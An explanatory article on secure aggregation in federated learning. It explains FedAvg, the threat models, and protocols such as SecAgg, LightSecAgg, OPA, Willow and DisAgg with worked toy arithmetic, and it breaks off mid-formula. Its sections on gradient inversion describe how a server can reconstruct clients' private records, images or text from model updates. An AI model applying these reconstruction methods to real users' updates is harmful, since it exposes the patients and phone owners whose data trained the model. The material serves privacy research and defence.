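# Secure aggregation in federated learning: what it protects and what it leaves exposed

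## Federated learning and why updates need protection

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without collecting the data in one place. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a coordinating server, which merges them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), while working at Google on models for phones. Secure aggregation is an optional cryptographic addition that reveals only the sum of the clients' changes to the server. It is used because the changes a client sends can contain much of the data used to compute them.

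### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides a typical round of training into five steps.

1. The server selects a group of available clients, the cohort. Phones usually volunteer only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
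2. Each selected client downloads the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and ends up with a slightly different model.
4. The clients send back their updates (lists of numbers that describe how the shared model should change) and the server combines them. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

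The usual way of combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from the 2016 paper. Write $w_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$ and $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. The client splits its data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, takes the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the model's error on the batch. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client has a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server computes

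$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k,$$

where the sums run over the cohort. Three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records would get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Averaging whole models often works poorly, but it can work well when the models start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was useless when they had started from different random weights, but it beat both networks when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, with every client beginning the round from the same $w_t$. Letting clients do more work between uploads cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the standard method, in which each client computes a single gradient per round.

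If client $k$ sends the update $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the same rule becomes $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,u_k$. Secure aggregation exploits the fact that the server can compute this without seeing any individual client's update. If clients multiply their updates by $n_k$ before sending them, the server needs only two totals, $\sum_k n_k u_k$ and $\sum_k n_k$.

### Phones and institutions

Federated learning happens in two different settings, cross-device and cross-silo. In cross-device training on phones, Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices. By their figures, the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are likely to drop out before it ends, because someone unplugged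 the phone or left the house. By 2019, Google's Gboard keyboard used cross-device federated learning, as did Apple's QuickType keyboard and its "Hey Siri" voice classifier.

The institutional setting has between two and a hundred clients, nearly always online, whose identities are known and who have a stake in the result. Researchers have proposed or described uses that include drug discovery, reinsurance risk and the mining of health records. The motive is clearest in medicine. Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many health systems that cannot easily pool them. In Canada, the Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes a system under development for analysing health data without moving patient information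 between institutions. However, the most prominent production systems run on devices, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

The settings place different demands on the cryptography. A protocol for phones has to keep working while devices that don't know each other constantly drop out. A protocol for five hospitals can rely on all of them taking part, but each hospital knows who the other four are, and such a small group provides little cover for any one hospital's update.

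### Why an update is not anonymous

*TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), correctly credits federated learning with mitigating privacy risks because raw data stays at its source. However, the model updates that leave the source still carry privacy risks.

Removing the client's name from an update does not hide what the update contains. FedAvg does not need the name, and McMahan and colleagues suggested sending updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. The same paper gives the example of a language model that represents text as a list of which words occur. If a phone sends the gradient for everything its user typed, the non-zero entries correspond exactly to the words typed. If those include a surname, a street and an illness, they could identify the user and reveal the illness even when the update is sent anonymously.

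Neural networks are less transparent than word lists, but the smallest case is just as bad. Take a linear layer, the basic building block of most networks, in which neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$ from an input $x$. Train it on a single example and let $c_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the sensitivity of the error to that neuron's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ji}} = c_j x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j.$$

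So the weight gradient for neuron $j$ is the input multiplied by one number, $c_j$, and the bias gradient is $c_j$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. Suppose the example is a patient aged 71 with a systolic blood pressure of 160 who smokes, coded as (71, 160, 1), and that $c_j$ is −0.02. The server receives −1.42, −3.2 and −0.02 for the weights and −0.02 for the bias, and recovers the patient's record by division. The same division works if the client sends the changes in its weights and bias after one training step instead of the gradients, because the learning rate multiplies both quantities and cancels.

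When a batch contains several examples, their contributions add up, and the division returns a blend of the inputs. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) show that with the right scaling this blend is an affine combination, meaning its coefficients sum to one, and they use that constraint to improve reconstructions. Still, the blend does not directly reveal any single record, so for some years larger batches looked like decent protection.

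*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to recover individual examples from a gradient that combines several. Many networks follow a linear layer with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative value, so an example affects a neuron's gradient only if it activates that neuron. In a wide layer, a few neurons will often respond to only one example, and dividing such a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that example exactly. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can compute what the recovered example contributed to every other neuron's gradient and subtract it. This leaves more neurons with only one unknown example, and the server can repeat the process on those.

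From one client's update, and without tampering with the model, this attack recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. It recovered 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered 48.4% in batches of 64. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the network was small, with 1,000 neurons in a fully connected first layer and random initial weights, and the client took a single training step. In a batch of 256 that the two researchers traced, the attack recovered 61 images before stalling. It recovered the unusual images first, which is a concern for medical data, where unusual patients are often the identifiable ones.

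### How far reconstruction reaches in practice

Larger models do not automatically protect clients' data. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that rebuilds text from one client's gradient on a modern language model, using a method related to the division trick. In the model's attention layers, the weight gradient is a product of two matrices, one of which holds the vectors that represent the client's words. If the batch has fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the layer has dimensions, the gradient generally determines a subspace that contains those vectors. The attack starts from guessed vectors, adjusts them until the model's internal states fall inside the subspace, and then looks up the nearest tokens in the vocabulary.

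For a batch of one 16-token sequence, the reconstructions on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model with about four billion parameters, scored 98.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens match regardless of order. For a batch of eight such sequences, the score was 92.2. On the smaller EmbeddingGemma-300M, which reads whole sequences at once and so prevents token-by-token recovery, the score fell from 90.8 for one sequence to 60.3 for sixteen. The attacker in these tests knows the batch size and the length of each sequence. The signal weakens as the number of tokens approaches the width of the layer. Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack against secure aggregation.

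Images appear harder to recover from updates. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the label and received updates computed from a single full-size photo. Their method guesses an image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the real one. They recovered recognisable content only from Swin-T, and even then only coarse structure. They conclude that such reconstruction by a server that follows the rules "appears improbable" in modern vision systems.

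This result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because their study leaves out closed-form attacks such as the division above, as well as attackers with a trained model of what the client's data looks like. It also leaves open whether the finding applies to text or tables. An update can also reveal private information when the recovered images are poor. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tried to recover five sketches from one client's update, produced by a single training step on only the network's last layer. The recovered drawings had an average similarity of 0.130, where 1 is a perfect match, and looked more like a typical member of each class than the private sketches. The attack still recovered all the labels, which in a hospital's data may be the diagnoses.

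The risk therefore depends on the architecture, the kind of data, the batch size and the amount of local training, and a patient or phone owner cannot check any of these. Regulators have had trouble assessing the risk too. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the locally trained weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project ended without an extension. A protocol that hides each participant's update from everyone else would make much of this argument unnecessary.

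### Who might look or interfere

"Everyone" needs a precise definition, because protections that work against one party can be worthless against another. TLS, in the last column, is Transport Layer Security, the ordinary encryption that web browsers indicate with a padlock.

| Party | What it can do | Does TLS stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Copy the traffic between client and server | Yes, as far as the contents go |
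| Honest-but-curious server | Follow the protocol, but study every message it receives | No |
| Dishonest server | Break the protocol as well, for example by sending out a doctored model | No |
| Colluding clients | Pool their secrets with one another or with the server | No |
| Malicious client | Send a false or manipulated update | No |
| Outside reader of records | Read logs or ledgers of who took part, when and how often | No |

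Avent and colleagues define the server adversary as someone with root access (full administrative control) to the server, whether by design or by breaking in. This includes an intruder or a single rogue administrator at an otherwise honest company. Collusion is also a plausible threat. The threat model in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a secure aggregation design, includes malicious users who conspire with other users and with the server to learn someone else's model.

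TLS doesn't protect updates from the server because it encrypts them only in transit. The client and server set up a shared secret key, which TLS uses to encrypt everything that passes between them and detect tampering. The server decrypts each update on arrival and can then run any computation on it. Someone tapping the connection gets only ciphertext, but can still see which device connected, when, and roughly how much it sent.

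Without another safeguard, clients must trust the operator to discard their updates. McMahan and colleagues argued that updates can and should be short-lived, since the server has no reason to keep them once it has applied them. This is good practice, but a client cannot verify that the server has deleted them.

Training on other people's data without holding it raises four questions. The first is whether others can read a client's update. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this by having clients add random-looking masks that cancel in the total. The second is what the sum reveals about the people whose data went into it, since the server must still receive the sum. The third is whether each contribution is honest, since a server that cannot read an update cannot inspect it for sabotage. The fourth is what the records reveal about who took part.

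## How masks that cancel hide each update

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, most of them at Google, used masks that cancel to build a protocol for phones. Later papers usually call it SecAgg. Phones generally can't connect to each other directly, so every message must pass through the server, and any phone may drop out at any moment. Upload bandwidth is limited, so the team wanted clients to send no more than twice the data of an unprotected upload.

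### Masks in pairs

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 12, 30 and 7, and the server should learn the total, 49, and nothing else. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means that results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99: 138 becomes 38, and −94 becomes 6. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random mask between 0 and 99. Clients 1 and 2 agree on $s_{12} = 45$, clients 1 and 3 on $s_{13} = 81$, and clients 2 and 3 on $s_{23} = 20$. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

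$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 12 + 45 + 81 = 138 \equiv 38 \\
y_2 &= 30 - 45 + 20 = 5 \\
y_3 &= 7 - 81 - 20 = -94 \equiv 6
\end{aligned}
$$

The server receives 38, 5 and 6 and adds them to get 49. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so none of them affects the total.

The server learns only the total from the three messages. The inputs 40, 4 and 5 also add up to 49, and with masks of 10, 88 and 11 they would have produced the same messages. For every set of three inputs with the right total, exactly 100 choices of masks lead to 38, 5 and 6, so the server has no basis in the messages for preferring one set to another, however much computing power it has. Without the wrapping, some messages would reveal an input. Two masks can add at most 198, so a message of 297 from client 1 would show that its input was 99.

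Real updates consist of positive and negative fractions, so clients must first convert them to whole numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), a short early version of the protocol, describes a conversion that clips each entry to a fixed range, scales it and rounds it. With a range of −1 to 1 and 16-bit integers, an entry of −0.25 becomes about 24,575.6 on a scale from 0 to 65,535. The client can round this up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes rounding by a fixed rule instead, and reports that the conversion did negligible harm to the trained model when the modulus was large enough, for example $2^{32}$.

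The modulus, $R$, must also be larger than any possible total. In the example, a true total of 149 would have reached the server as 49. If $n$ clients each hold entries between 0 and $R_U - 1$, the smallest sufficient modulus is $R = n(R_U - 1) + 1$. For 1,024 clients with 16-bit entries, each masked entry takes 26 bits.

### Advertising keys

An update with a million entries needs a mask with a million entries for every pair of clients. Sending these masks between clients would take far more bandwidth than sending the updates. Instead, each pair agrees on a short random seed and expands it with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a seed into a long sequence of numbers. Both clients therefore compute the same mask, which looks random to anyone without the seed. The 2017 prototype used the AES cipher as its generator.

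The pair still has to agree on a seed through a server that can read everything they send, so they use Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In a small example, the prime 11 and the base 2 are public. Client 1 picks the secret number 3 and publishes $2^3 = 8$. Client 2 picks 4 and publishes 5, because $2^4 = 16 \equiv 5$ modulo 11. Client 1 raises client 2's public number to its own secret power, $5^3 = 125 \equiv 4$, and client 2 computes $8^4 = 4096 \equiv 4$. Both get 4 because both have computed $2^{3 \times 4}$ modulo 11. The server has seen only 8 and 5. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trying every exponent, but the prototype used a 256-bit elliptic curve, on which nobody knows a practical way to recover the secrets from the published values with an ordinary computer. Each client then hashes the shared result to get the seed.

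In the first round, each client creates two key pairs, keeps the private keys, and sends the public keys to the server. One pair is for agreeing on mask seeds, and the other is for encrypting messages to other clients. The server waits until at least $t$ clients have replied, where $t$ is a threshold set in advance, then sends everyone the list of public keys. In the version of the protocol meant to withstand a dishonest server, clients also sign their public keys so that the server cannot insert its own.

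### Sharing secrets

The masks cancel only if every client sends its masked input. Suppose client 3 loses its connection before sending its own. The server holds 38 and 5, which add up to 43, but this sum includes masks that clients 1 and 2 added and client 3 never subtracted. These leftover masks come to $81 + 20 = 101$, or 1 modulo 100. Once the server subtracts them, it has 42, the correct total of 12 and 30.

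To do this, the server needs client 3's masks after client 3 has dropped out. If it asked clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with client 3, either of them might drop out before answering and leave more masks to remove. With many clients, this could take many rounds. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have every client leave its secrets with the others in advance, in a form that no small group of them can read.

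Clients use Shamir secret sharing, which splits a secret into $n$ shares so that any $t$ of them recover it and any smaller number reveal nothing. With $t = 2$, the shares are points on a straight line whose value at zero is the secret. To share the number 4 modulo 11, a client picks a random slope, say 3, and computes $f(x) = 4 + 3x$ at the points 1, 2 and 3, which gives the shares 7, 10 and 2. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. One share reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line through that share's point with the secret as its value at zero. A higher threshold needs a polynomial with more random coefficients.

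Each client splits the private key it uses to generate its masks in this way, encrypts one share for each of the other clients, and sends the shares through the server. If the client later drops out, $t$ of the remaining clients send their shares of its key to the server. The server rebuilds the key, combines it with the remaining clients' public keys, and regenerates every mask that the missing client had in common with them.

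Recovering a missing client's masks solves the dropout problem but can expose that client's input. Suppose client 3 was only slow, and its message, 6, arrives just after the server has recovered its masks. Client 3 had subtracted a total of 101 from its input, so the server adds 101 back and gets 107, which reduces to 7, client 3's exact input. An ordinary network delay could reveal an input this way even to a server that follows every rule. A dishonest server could do this whenever it liked by claiming that a client had dropped out.

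For this reason every client adds a second, private mask. It expands this mask from a random private seed $b_i$ and gives the other clients shares of the seed too. To help the server remove the masks, the surviving clients send it shares of the private seed for each client whose masked update arrived, and shares of the key for each client that dropped out. An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client.

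If the private masks are 50, 64 and 33, the three messages become 88, 69 and 39. If client 3 drops out, the server adds 88 and 69 to get 157, which is 57 modulo 100. It subtracts the private masks of clients 1 and 2, which total 114, or 14, to get 43, and then subtracts the leftover 1 to get 42 as before. If client 3's 39 then arrives late, adding back the leftover 1 gives 40, which is client 3's input plus a private mask of 33 that the server cannot recover.

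### Sending masked inputs

In the third round the clients finally send their updates. Client $i$ has an update $x_i$ in integer form. For every client $j$ whose shares it received in the previous round, it computes the common seed $k_{ij}$ and then sends

$$
y_i = x_i + \mathrm{PRG}(b_i) + \sum_{j > i} \mathrm{PRG}(k_{ij}) - \sum_{j < i} \mathrm{PRG}(k_{ij}) \pmod{R}.
$$

PRG is the pseudorandom generator, and every term is a list of numbers as long as the update. Secrecy was absolute in the three-client example, but the masks now come from short seeds, so it depends on the assumption that nobody can work out the seeds or tell the expanded masks from truly random numbers.

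### Checking consistency and unmasking

The server now knows which masked updates have arrived and which clients have dropped out, but the clients must rely on what it tells them. A dishonest server could tell half of them that client 3 survived and the other half that it dropped out. The first half would send shares of client 3's private seed, and the second half would send shares of its key. With enough shares of each, the server could remove both of client 3's masks.

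The fourth round prevents this. The server sends every surviving client the list of survivors, and each client signs the list it received. The server then forwards the signatures, and a client continues only if it receives at least $t$ valid signatures on its own list. If $t$ is more than half the clients and all of them are honest, two conflicting lists cannot both collect enough signatures. The threshold must be higher when some clients collude with the server. If everyone trusts the server to follow the protocol, this round and the signatures are unnecessary.

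In the last round, each client sends the server one share of the private seed of each client on the list and one share of the key of each client that dropped out after the sharing round. The server rebuilds the seeds and keys, regenerates the masks and subtracts them from the total. A client that disappears after sending its masked update still counts in the sum, because the others hold shares of its private seed. If fewer than $t$ clients answer, the server can't recover the total.

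### What it costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update unmasked, assuming 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits per entry instead of 16 so that the sum across clients fits, which alone multiplies the data by 1.63. Keys and secret shares account for the rest.

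The keys and shares take more space as the cohort grows, since every client exchanges them with every other. With 16,384 clients and the same update size, the factor rises to 3.62, well over the team's target. But the keys and shares do not grow with the model, so the factor falls back to 1.98 for updates of about 17 million entries.

Computation grows faster. Each client has to generate one full-length mask for every other client, so twice as many clients means about twice as much work for each of them. The server's work depends heavily on dropouts. These are the times from the 2017 prototype, a single-threaded Java program handling updates with 100,000 entries:

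| Clients | Each client's time, no dropouts | Server's time, no dropouts | Server's time, 10% drop out | Server's time, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

The server removes one private mask for each client that stays. For each client that leaves, it must regenerate the masks that client shared with every remaining client. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server regenerates 90,000 shared masks and removes 900 private ones. The tests assumed that clients leave at the worst moment, after sharing secrets and before sending the masked update. But dropout is common, and Avent and colleagues put the usual share of phones that drop out at 5% or more. In the worst case, the server's work grows with the length of the update times the square of the number of clients.

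These times don't include network communication. When the team ran the clients and the server in separate data centres, with fewer than 1% of clients dropping out, a sum over 1,000 clients took about 28 seconds.

### Fewer neighbours

Much of this overhead comes from pairing every client with every other. In SecAgg+ (Bell et al., 2020), each client shares masks and secrets only with a small random set of neighbours. The size of this set grows with the logarithm of the number of clients, $n$ (So et al., 2021, *LightSecAgg*). This cuts the number of masks the server may have to rebuild from the order of $n^2$ to $n \log n$. For 1,000 clients, leaving aside constant factors, that is roughly 10,000 masks instead of a million.

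The masks still cancel, but clients' privacy now depends on how the network is linked. Suppose clients 1 and 2 share a mask, clients 3 and 4 share another, and there are no other links. The masks cancel within each pair, so the server learns two subtotals instead of one total. Dropouts can have the same effect by splitting a connected network into separate pieces. Bonawitz and colleagues considered using fewer links in 2017 but put it off, partly because a dishonest server that knows which clients are linked could choose which ones to report as missing.

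If all of a client's neighbours collude with the server, they can give it every pairwise mask the client used. The server gets the private mask in the normal course of the protocol, so it can then unmask the client's update. Choosing neighbours at random makes this unlikely when only a limited share of clients collude. SecAgg+ handles random dropouts with high probability, whereas the original protocol handles any set of dropouts up to its limit. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) also point out in *OPA* that SecAgg+ guarantees only that each honest client's update will be added to those of at least a certain fraction of the other honest clients.

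### Recovering one combined mask

In SecAgg+, the server still does more work for every client that drops out. LightSecAgg avoids this by replacing pairwise masks with a single random mask per client. Each client sends encoded pieces of its mask to the other clients. The server needs only the sum of the remaining clients' masks, which it can recover in one step however many clients drop out.

An example from So and colleagues has three clients. Client $i$ picks a mask $z_i$ and some random noise $r_i$. It gives client 1 the piece $-z_i + r_i$, client 2 the piece $2z_i + r_i$ and client 3 the piece $z_i + r_i$. The noise makes any single piece useless. Suppose this time client 1 drops out. Client 2 has input 30, mask 64 and noise 10, and client 3 has input 7, mask 33 and noise 25. Working modulo 100 again, the server receives $30 + 64 = 94$ and $7 + 33 = 40$, which add up to 34.

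Each survivor then adds its pieces of the two surviving masks and sends the server only the sum. Client 2 has $2 \times 64 + 10 = 138$ and $2 \times 33 + 25 = 91$, which add up to 29 modulo 100. Client 3 has $64 + 10 = 74$ and $33 + 25 = 58$, which add up to 32. The server subtracts 32 from 29 to get −3, which is 97 modulo 100, the sum of the two masks. It then subtracts 97 from 34 to get 37 modulo 100, the correct total of 30 and 7. The real protocol works modulo a prime so that the server can do the necessary divisions whichever clients survive.

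A late update stays hidden here because the server has received only the sum of the other clients' masks. But clients must not answer for two different lists of survivors, because if the lists differed by one client, the server could subtract one combined mask from the other to get that client's mask. So and colleagues assume that the server and the clients all follow the protocol, although some may pool what they see. If the protocol has to withstand $T$ colluding clients and $D$ dropouts among $N$ clients, then $T + D$ must be less than $N$, so withstanding more colluding clients lowers the number of dropouts it can tolerate.

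In tests with up to 200 clients, the aggregation step ran about 13 times as fast as SecAgg and about 4 times as fast as SecAgg+. A whole training round ran between 3.4 and 12.7 times as fast as with SecAgg. The gain was smallest for the largest model, where training itself took up much of the time. The method uses more bandwidth because clients exchange pieces of full-length masks instead of short seeds. With 200 clients, protection against 100 colluders and allowance for 20 dropouts, each client sends pieces totaling 2.5 times the size of the model, according to the paper's formula, on top of the masked update. Clients can send the pieces while they are still training, so this need not slow the round down much.

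LightSecAgg can also combine updates from clients that started training at different times. Pairwise masks don't allow this, because clients have to know in advance whose updates the server will add to theirs.

### Encryption that adds

Additively homomorphic encryption is another way to reach the same total. It lets anyone combine two ciphertexts into a ciphertext of the sum of the two messages. All the clients encrypt their updates with one public key, the server combines the ciphertexts without being able to read them, and whoever holds the private key decrypts the total. The private key would also decrypt each client's update, so the server must not hold it. If every hospital in a consortium holds it, any one of them could expose the others' updates by passing it to the server. A separate organisation could hold the key if it does not collude with the server, or the key could be split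 among a committee so that decryption takes several members. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) identify two practical drawbacks of the simple version: the ciphertexts are larger than the updates, and committee members have to handle data as long as the model. The key holders also need proof that they are decrypting the full total, since a dishonest server could send them one client's ciphertext instead.

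### Clients that speak once

SecAgg, SecAgg+ and LightSecAgg all make clients wait for one another. Bell-Clark and colleagues give the example of phones that check in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 phones takes over 15 minutes, and the first ones may have dropped out by then. Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need to keep devices online through several rounds has limited its use.

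Someone has to take part after the updates arrive to make sure that the server can unmask only one total. Ideally, each client would send one message and leave, but a server that needed only those messages could compute the total for any group it chose. It could subtract the total for all clients but one from the total for all clients, which would reveal the remaining client's update. Several recent protocols give the job of preventing this to a small committee, usually made up of other clients.

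OPA, presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, uses a pseudorandom generator for which expanding the sum of several seeds gives the sum of their separate masks. As a toy example, let the generator multiply a seed by 37 modulo 100. Seeds of 5, 9 and 4 give masks of 85, 33 and 48, which turn the inputs 12, 30 and 7 into 97, 63 and 55. These masked inputs add up to 15 modulo 100. The seeds add up to 18, which expands to $37 \times 18 = 666$, or 66 modulo 100. Subtracting 66 from 15 gives −51, or 49 modulo 100, which is the sum of the original inputs.

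A server could easily reverse multiplication by 37, so the version of OPA that Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou tested instead multiplies a long seed by a large public table of numbers and rounds the results. Nobody knows an efficient way to undo this. Because of the rounding, the masks add up only approximately, so clients space out their encoded values enough for the server to correct the small errors.

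Each client sends its masked update to the server and Shamir shares of its seed to the committee. Adding Shamir shares of several secrets gives a share of their sum, so each committee member adds the shares it has received and sends the server the result, which is one number or a short list of numbers. The server can then rebuild the sum of the seeds but no single seed. It expands this sum once to get the combined mask, then removes that mask from the total of the masked updates. Ordinary clients and committee members each send one message per training round, and the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. With 1,000 clients, the server's computation took 0.31 seconds.

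Clients have to trust that most of the committee is honest and stays online. OPA requires the fractions of corrupt members and dropouts to total less than a third. The committee can change every round, and public randomness determines its members so that the server cannot choose ones who would collude with it. Clients also need a reliable way to get committee members' encryption keys, because a server that substituted its own keys could read the shares. Each client's single message is also fairly large. By Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's figures, a client with a 50,000-entry update uploads 2.36 MB, or about 47 bytes per entry, compared with two bytes for an unencrypted 16-bit entry.

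Willow, from a team at Google, combines a similar idea with homomorphic encryption. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key, using a scheme in which adding ciphertexts gives an encryption of the summed updates under the summed keys. It then encrypts that key with the public key of a committee of decryptors and sends both ciphertexts to the server in one message. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which can decrypt only the sum of the updates. Because the keys are short, the committee's work doesn't depend on the length of the updates. For updates with 100,000 entries, each client uploads less than 500 KB, and the server computes for about 0.4 seconds per client.

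Clients do not need a registry of one another's identities, and the cryptography remains secure even if all but one of them are corrupt. But they must trust that a majority of the decryptors are honest. If the server may be dishonest, they also need a group of verifiers with an honest majority to check that the server has counted each client at most once. Decryptors can serve as verifiers.

Bell-Clark and colleagues write that Willow's decryptors can reuse their keys, so a committee set up once can serve many sums. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou doubt that Willow can avoid a new two-round setup before each training round. They also count its fixed committee as a disadvantage because members have to keep secrets and speak more than once, neither of which OPA requires of its members.

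Adding up keys also allows an attack. A corrupt client that can see other clients' encrypted keys can combine them, without knowing any of them, into an encryption of minus their sum, and submit that as its own key. The other keys then cancel, so if one more honest client joins, the sum is that client's key alone, and a server working with the attacker can read its update. Willow therefore requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the client knows the key it encrypted without revealing the key. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, found a gap in the argument that this stops the attack. The proofs must meet a stricter standard called simulation extractability, which roughly means that seeing other clients' proofs does not help an attacker produce a valid one for a key it does not know.

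WillowFold also greatly reduces the verifiers' work. In Willow, their total work grows in proportion to the number of clients. In WillowFold, the server builds up a compact proof that it has combined the contributions correctly, and the committee's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients. For 8 million clients, the proof is under 60 KB and takes less than a second to check. The server keeps only a 4-byte identifier for each client, compared with 1.5 KB in Willow, which reduces storage for 8 million clients from 12 GB to 32 MB.

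Google has started to adopt the one-message approach. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova, who also worked on Willow and WillowFold, announced a system in which each phone sends one encrypted message and small committees of clients help decrypt the total. The server's part runs inside trusted hardware as a second layer of protection. The system's first use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, which involves adding up statistics, not training a model.

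### Sharing the updates themselves

DisAgg (Mehmood et al., 2026) uses no masks. Each client splits its update into Shamir-style shares and sends them, encrypted, to a committee of clients called Aggregators. Each Aggregator adds up the shares it receives and passes on only the total.

With two Aggregators and the familiar inputs, the clients could use the lines $12 + 5x$, $30 + 11x$ and $7 + 2x$. The first Aggregator gets the values at $x = 1$, which are 17, 41 and 9, and reports 67. The second gets the values at $x = 2$, which are 22, 52 and 11, and reports 85. The server draws the line through these two totals. It rises by 18 at each step, so its value at zero is 49. (A real system would work modulo a prime, so that the shares reveal nothing about the size of the inputs.)

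This requires little work from ordinary clients, who don't have to expand seeds or do heavy cryptography on their updates. In simulations with 100,000 clients on 5G connections and updates of 100,000 entries, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. But the Aggregators have to download shares of every client's update. Clients reduce the size of these downloads by packing many entries into each share, which requires a larger committee. Even so, in the most demanding case that Mehmood and colleagues consider, with a million clients, a million entries and 1,607 Aggregators, each Aggregator would download more than 12 GB per training round, compared with about 32 MB for a member of OPA's committee.

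The team calculates that a different setting could cut the download to about 269 MB and still be three times as fast as OPA. Their formula for download size implies that this would take more than 59,000 Aggregators, about 6% of the clients in the round. Aggregators do not contribute their own updates in a round when they serve.

DisAgg also requires clients to trust the committee more than OPA or Willow does. In those protocols, committee members who conspired without the server would have only keys or seeds, and no updates to use them on. In DisAgg, enough conspiring Aggregators could reconstruct every client's update without the server. The protocol sets the committee's size to make this extremely unlikely, provided that members are drawn at random from a population in which only a limited fraction collude. In the basic version, the server selects the members, and clients have to trust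 it to choose fairly. Mehmood and colleagues recommend a public source of randomness where that trust is lacking.

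## Who is kept out, and on what assumptions

Cryptographers expect secure aggregation protocols, whatever their design, to ensure that the server and any clients colluding with it learn nothing about the other clients' updates except their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues make this precise by proving that someone who knew only that sum and the colluding clients' own updates could have fabricated everything the colluders see. So whatever the colluders can work out about the other clients, they could have worked out from the sum and their own updates.

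### Forged messages

In the three-client example, with inputs of 12, 30 and 7, the server received 38, 5 and 6. Suppose a forger, which cryptographers call a simulator, knows only that the total is 49. The forger picks 71 and 90 at random, then chooses 88, the one number between 0 and 99 that brings the total to 49 modulo 100. In the real protocol, the masks make every set of three numbers with that total equally likely, so nobody can tell real messages from forged ones. Any method for learning client 2's input from the real messages would therefore work equally well on the forgeries, which contain no information about that input beyond the total.

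SecAgg also produces public keys, encrypted shares and lists of survivors, and a simulator has to forge those too. Bonawitz and colleagues start from the real messages and replace one part at a time. They replace the keys that protect the shares with random keys, the encrypted shares with encrypted zeros, the expanded masks with truly random numbers, and finally the masked updates with random lists that have the right sum. Detecting any of these changes would require breaking the key agreement, the encryption or the pseudorandom generator. After the last change, the messages no longer depend on any honest client's individual update.

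Let $C$ be the set of colluding clients, $x_i$ the update of client $i$, and $U_3$ the set of clients whose masked updates arrive. If $C$ has fewer than $t$ members, where $t$ is the threshold for secret sharing, then

$$
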